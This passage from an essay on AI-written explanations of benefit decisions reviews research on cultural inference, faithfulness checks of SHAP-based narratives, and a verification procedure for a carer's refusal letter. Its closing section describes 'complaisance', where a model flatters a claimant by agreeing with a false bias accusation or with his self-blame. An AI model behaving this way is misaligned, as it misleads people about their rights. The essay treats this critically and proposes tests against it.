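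Lukassen and colleagues also found that text raised the readers' confidence regardless of its content. Language models may react to text differently from people, so this result is weak evidence of how people would respond, but it is a reason to run the same tests on them.

A simple test of the carer's letter could be to ask people who had read it which number of hours the office had used and what they would do if it was wrong. Some would receive a letter that left out the weekend hours, along with the form it was based on, and others would receive a letter with the right total. A good version of the letter would help readers object when the total was wrong without making them object when it was right. The community health workers who mistook highlighted patches on a doll for jaundice might well have said they understood the chart, and only questions about particular patches revealed the mistake.

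### Guessing who the reader is

Fitting an explanation to a reader requires knowing something about them. People rarely describe themselves to a chatbot, so a model may infer this from their names, spelling or shopping habits. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models make such inferences and use them. In one conversation, a customer mentions buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac and asks what temperature a picture shows. The answer should be in Celsius, whereas an American customer should get Fahrenheit.

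The researchers wrote versions for ten countries, with different numbers of clues. After one clue, the best models from each company could name the customer's country about 80% of the time when asked, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. They could work out where the customer was from, and knew which units people use there, but often failed to choose units accordingly. When the prompt told them to infer the customer's background before answering, most of the gap closed in the larger models.

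Units are unusually safe to adapt, because most countries have a standard and a wrong guess does little harm. Miao and colleagues chose them partly for this reason, and warn that adapting other things can reinforce stereotypes or overlook people who belong to two cultures. A wrong guess in an explanation could do more harm. Suppose the benefits office's model infers from the carer's Indian surname that he shares his duties with a large family, and leaves out the part about adding more hours. Every sentence in the letter would be true, but the carer would not learn of his remedy because of a guess about his home life.

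An office can avoid most of this by asking people what they need. A form can offer a choice of language, large print or a phone call, and a temperature can appear in both units. The carer's answers should change the wording and format of his letter, but not the reasons for the refusal or his right to a review.

Kianimoghadam Jouneghani (2026), in *Culturally Adaptive Explainable LLM Assessment for Multilingual Information Disorder*, proposes drawing on people who know the local context. The task is to find manipulative passages in Farsi and Italian news and explain what is wrong with them:

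1. Native speakers mark problematic passages in news articles and write down their reasons.
2. For each new article, software finds the most similar articles in the same language, again by cosine similarity.
3. The model receives instructions in English, the similar articles with the human-written reasons, and the new article.
4. It marks a passage, rates how serious the problem is and explains why.

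If a Farsi article blames the country's economic troubles entirely on sanctions, an ordinary prompt might produce the complaint that the article lacks verified data. Local examples are meant to get the model to identify a familiar political scapegoat instead. This improvement is still a hypothesis. In a planned pilot, five native speakers of each language will compare explanations of 100 articles without knowing which method produced them.

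The way the method selects examples could cause bias. It discards an article when annotators disagree about whether it is problematic. When they agree that it is problematic but give different reasons or ratings, the method keeps only the annotation with the longest explanation. The remaining examples would make a community look more united than it is, and a reader might mistake one annotator's politics for the local view. The pilot would measure how well an explanation suits the culture and resembles a human one, but not whether it reflects why the model marked the passage. The deletion tests that Banerjee and colleagues used on Hindi and Arabic explanations could help to check this.

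### Evidence first, then the wording

It is safer to give the language model reasons to put into words than to ask it for reasons, as Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose. In *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanation methods, separate methods estimate how much each word influenced a classifier, and the language model only describes their scores. One of its examples is the film review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", which a classifier got wrong.

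The wording can still introduce mistakes, so He and Martens (2026) add a check in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. One language model writes a short account from a table of SHAP scores. Another extracts the rank, direction of influence and value that the account gives for each factor. A simple rule, rather than a language model, compares these claims with the table and reports any mismatch, and the first model revises the account.

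In an example about a student, the account gave the student's score for going out as 5 when the table had 4, reversed the influence of weekend drinking, and swapped the ranks of going out and past failures. The check caught all three errors. In the best case, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of revision cut the number of unfaithful accounts by 90%.

Together with the safeguards that Meske and colleagues propose, this suggests a procedure for the carer's office:

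1. Staff collect evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself: the form, the summary, the rule, the official's decision and the results of rerunning the model.
2. They put it into a short record, with a source for each statement.
3. People who know the benefit rules decide what each audience must receive. The carer's list includes the number of hours, where it came from and how to get a review.
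4. The carer chooses a language and format.
5. A language model writes the letter using only the record.
6. A separate step lists every claim in the letter and compares it with the record and with the carer's list.
7. The model corrects any errors. If some remain after a few rounds, a member of staff writes the letter.

The check in step 6 might find the following:

| In the draft letter | In the record | Result |
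| --- | --- | --- |
| "We counted 20 hours of care a week." | 20 hours, from the summary | Keep |
| "The rules require 35 hours." | 30 hours | Correct the number |
| "Weekend care does not count." | No such rule | Delete |
| Nothing about a review | He can ask for one until 14 March | Add |

A letter is harder to check than an account of a table. He and Martens had a fixed set of numbers to compare, but a claim like "Weekend care does not count" could be worded in many ways, and the model that extracts the claims might miss one. If the letter is in Hindi, the extraction has to work in Hindi too. A member of staff should probably also read a sample of the letters that refuse someone money.

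### Errors that survive the check

The check compares the wording with the evidence, so it can't detect evidence that is wrong. He and Martens assume that the SHAP scores are faithful to the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this assumption for features inside a language model by changing them and observing the effects. In the simpler of its two set-ups, the sizes of the SHAP scores correlated at only 0.26 with the sizes of the effects, and the scores didn't reliably indicate the direction of the effects. A letter could match such scores perfectly and still tell the reader the opposite of what happened. The carer's office is in a better position because its main evidence is a form that anyone can read.

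Omissions are also easy to miss. He and Martens's system doesn't count a missing value as an error. *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, checks for omissions by measuring the share of total SHAP importance that belongs to the factors an account mentions. Its accounts covered 94%, but the remaining 6% might contain the one factor a patient could correct. The list in step 3 is a better safeguard because it is based on what the reader has to do rather than how much each factor weighed.

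*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns, citing earlier research, that language models may reverse the direction of an influence that seems counterintuitive. This reversal would have hidden the problem with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign. A rule that compares the direction in the explanation with the direction in the original evidence would catch the change.

The same paper measures whether accounts differ between social groups in accuracy, coverage and tone. Two accounts can contain the same facts while one sounds encouraging and the other discouraging. The benefits office could test for this by generating letters from one record, changing only the claimant's name. If some letters warmly invite the claimant to ask for a review and others only state the deadline, every letter might pass the factual check, but some claimants would be less likely to use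 their rights.

A model is most likely to flatter readers when they can reply. One expert whom Meske and colleagues interviewed warned of "complaisance", the tendency of models to accommodate the user with embellished answers. Suppose the carer writes back, "You refused me because I'm a man, didn't you?" A complaisant model might apologise for the bias, and he would then prepare a discrimination complaint when he only needs to point to page 6. If he wrote, "I suppose I just don't do enough," the model might agree too, and he would give up.

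Every reply therefore needs the same check as the letter. The office can also test the system for flattery before using it by sending the same question with opposite opinions attached and comparing the claims in the answers. The tone may differ, since an angry person and a discouraged one need different words, but both people should be told that the office counted 20 hours and that they can ask for a review.
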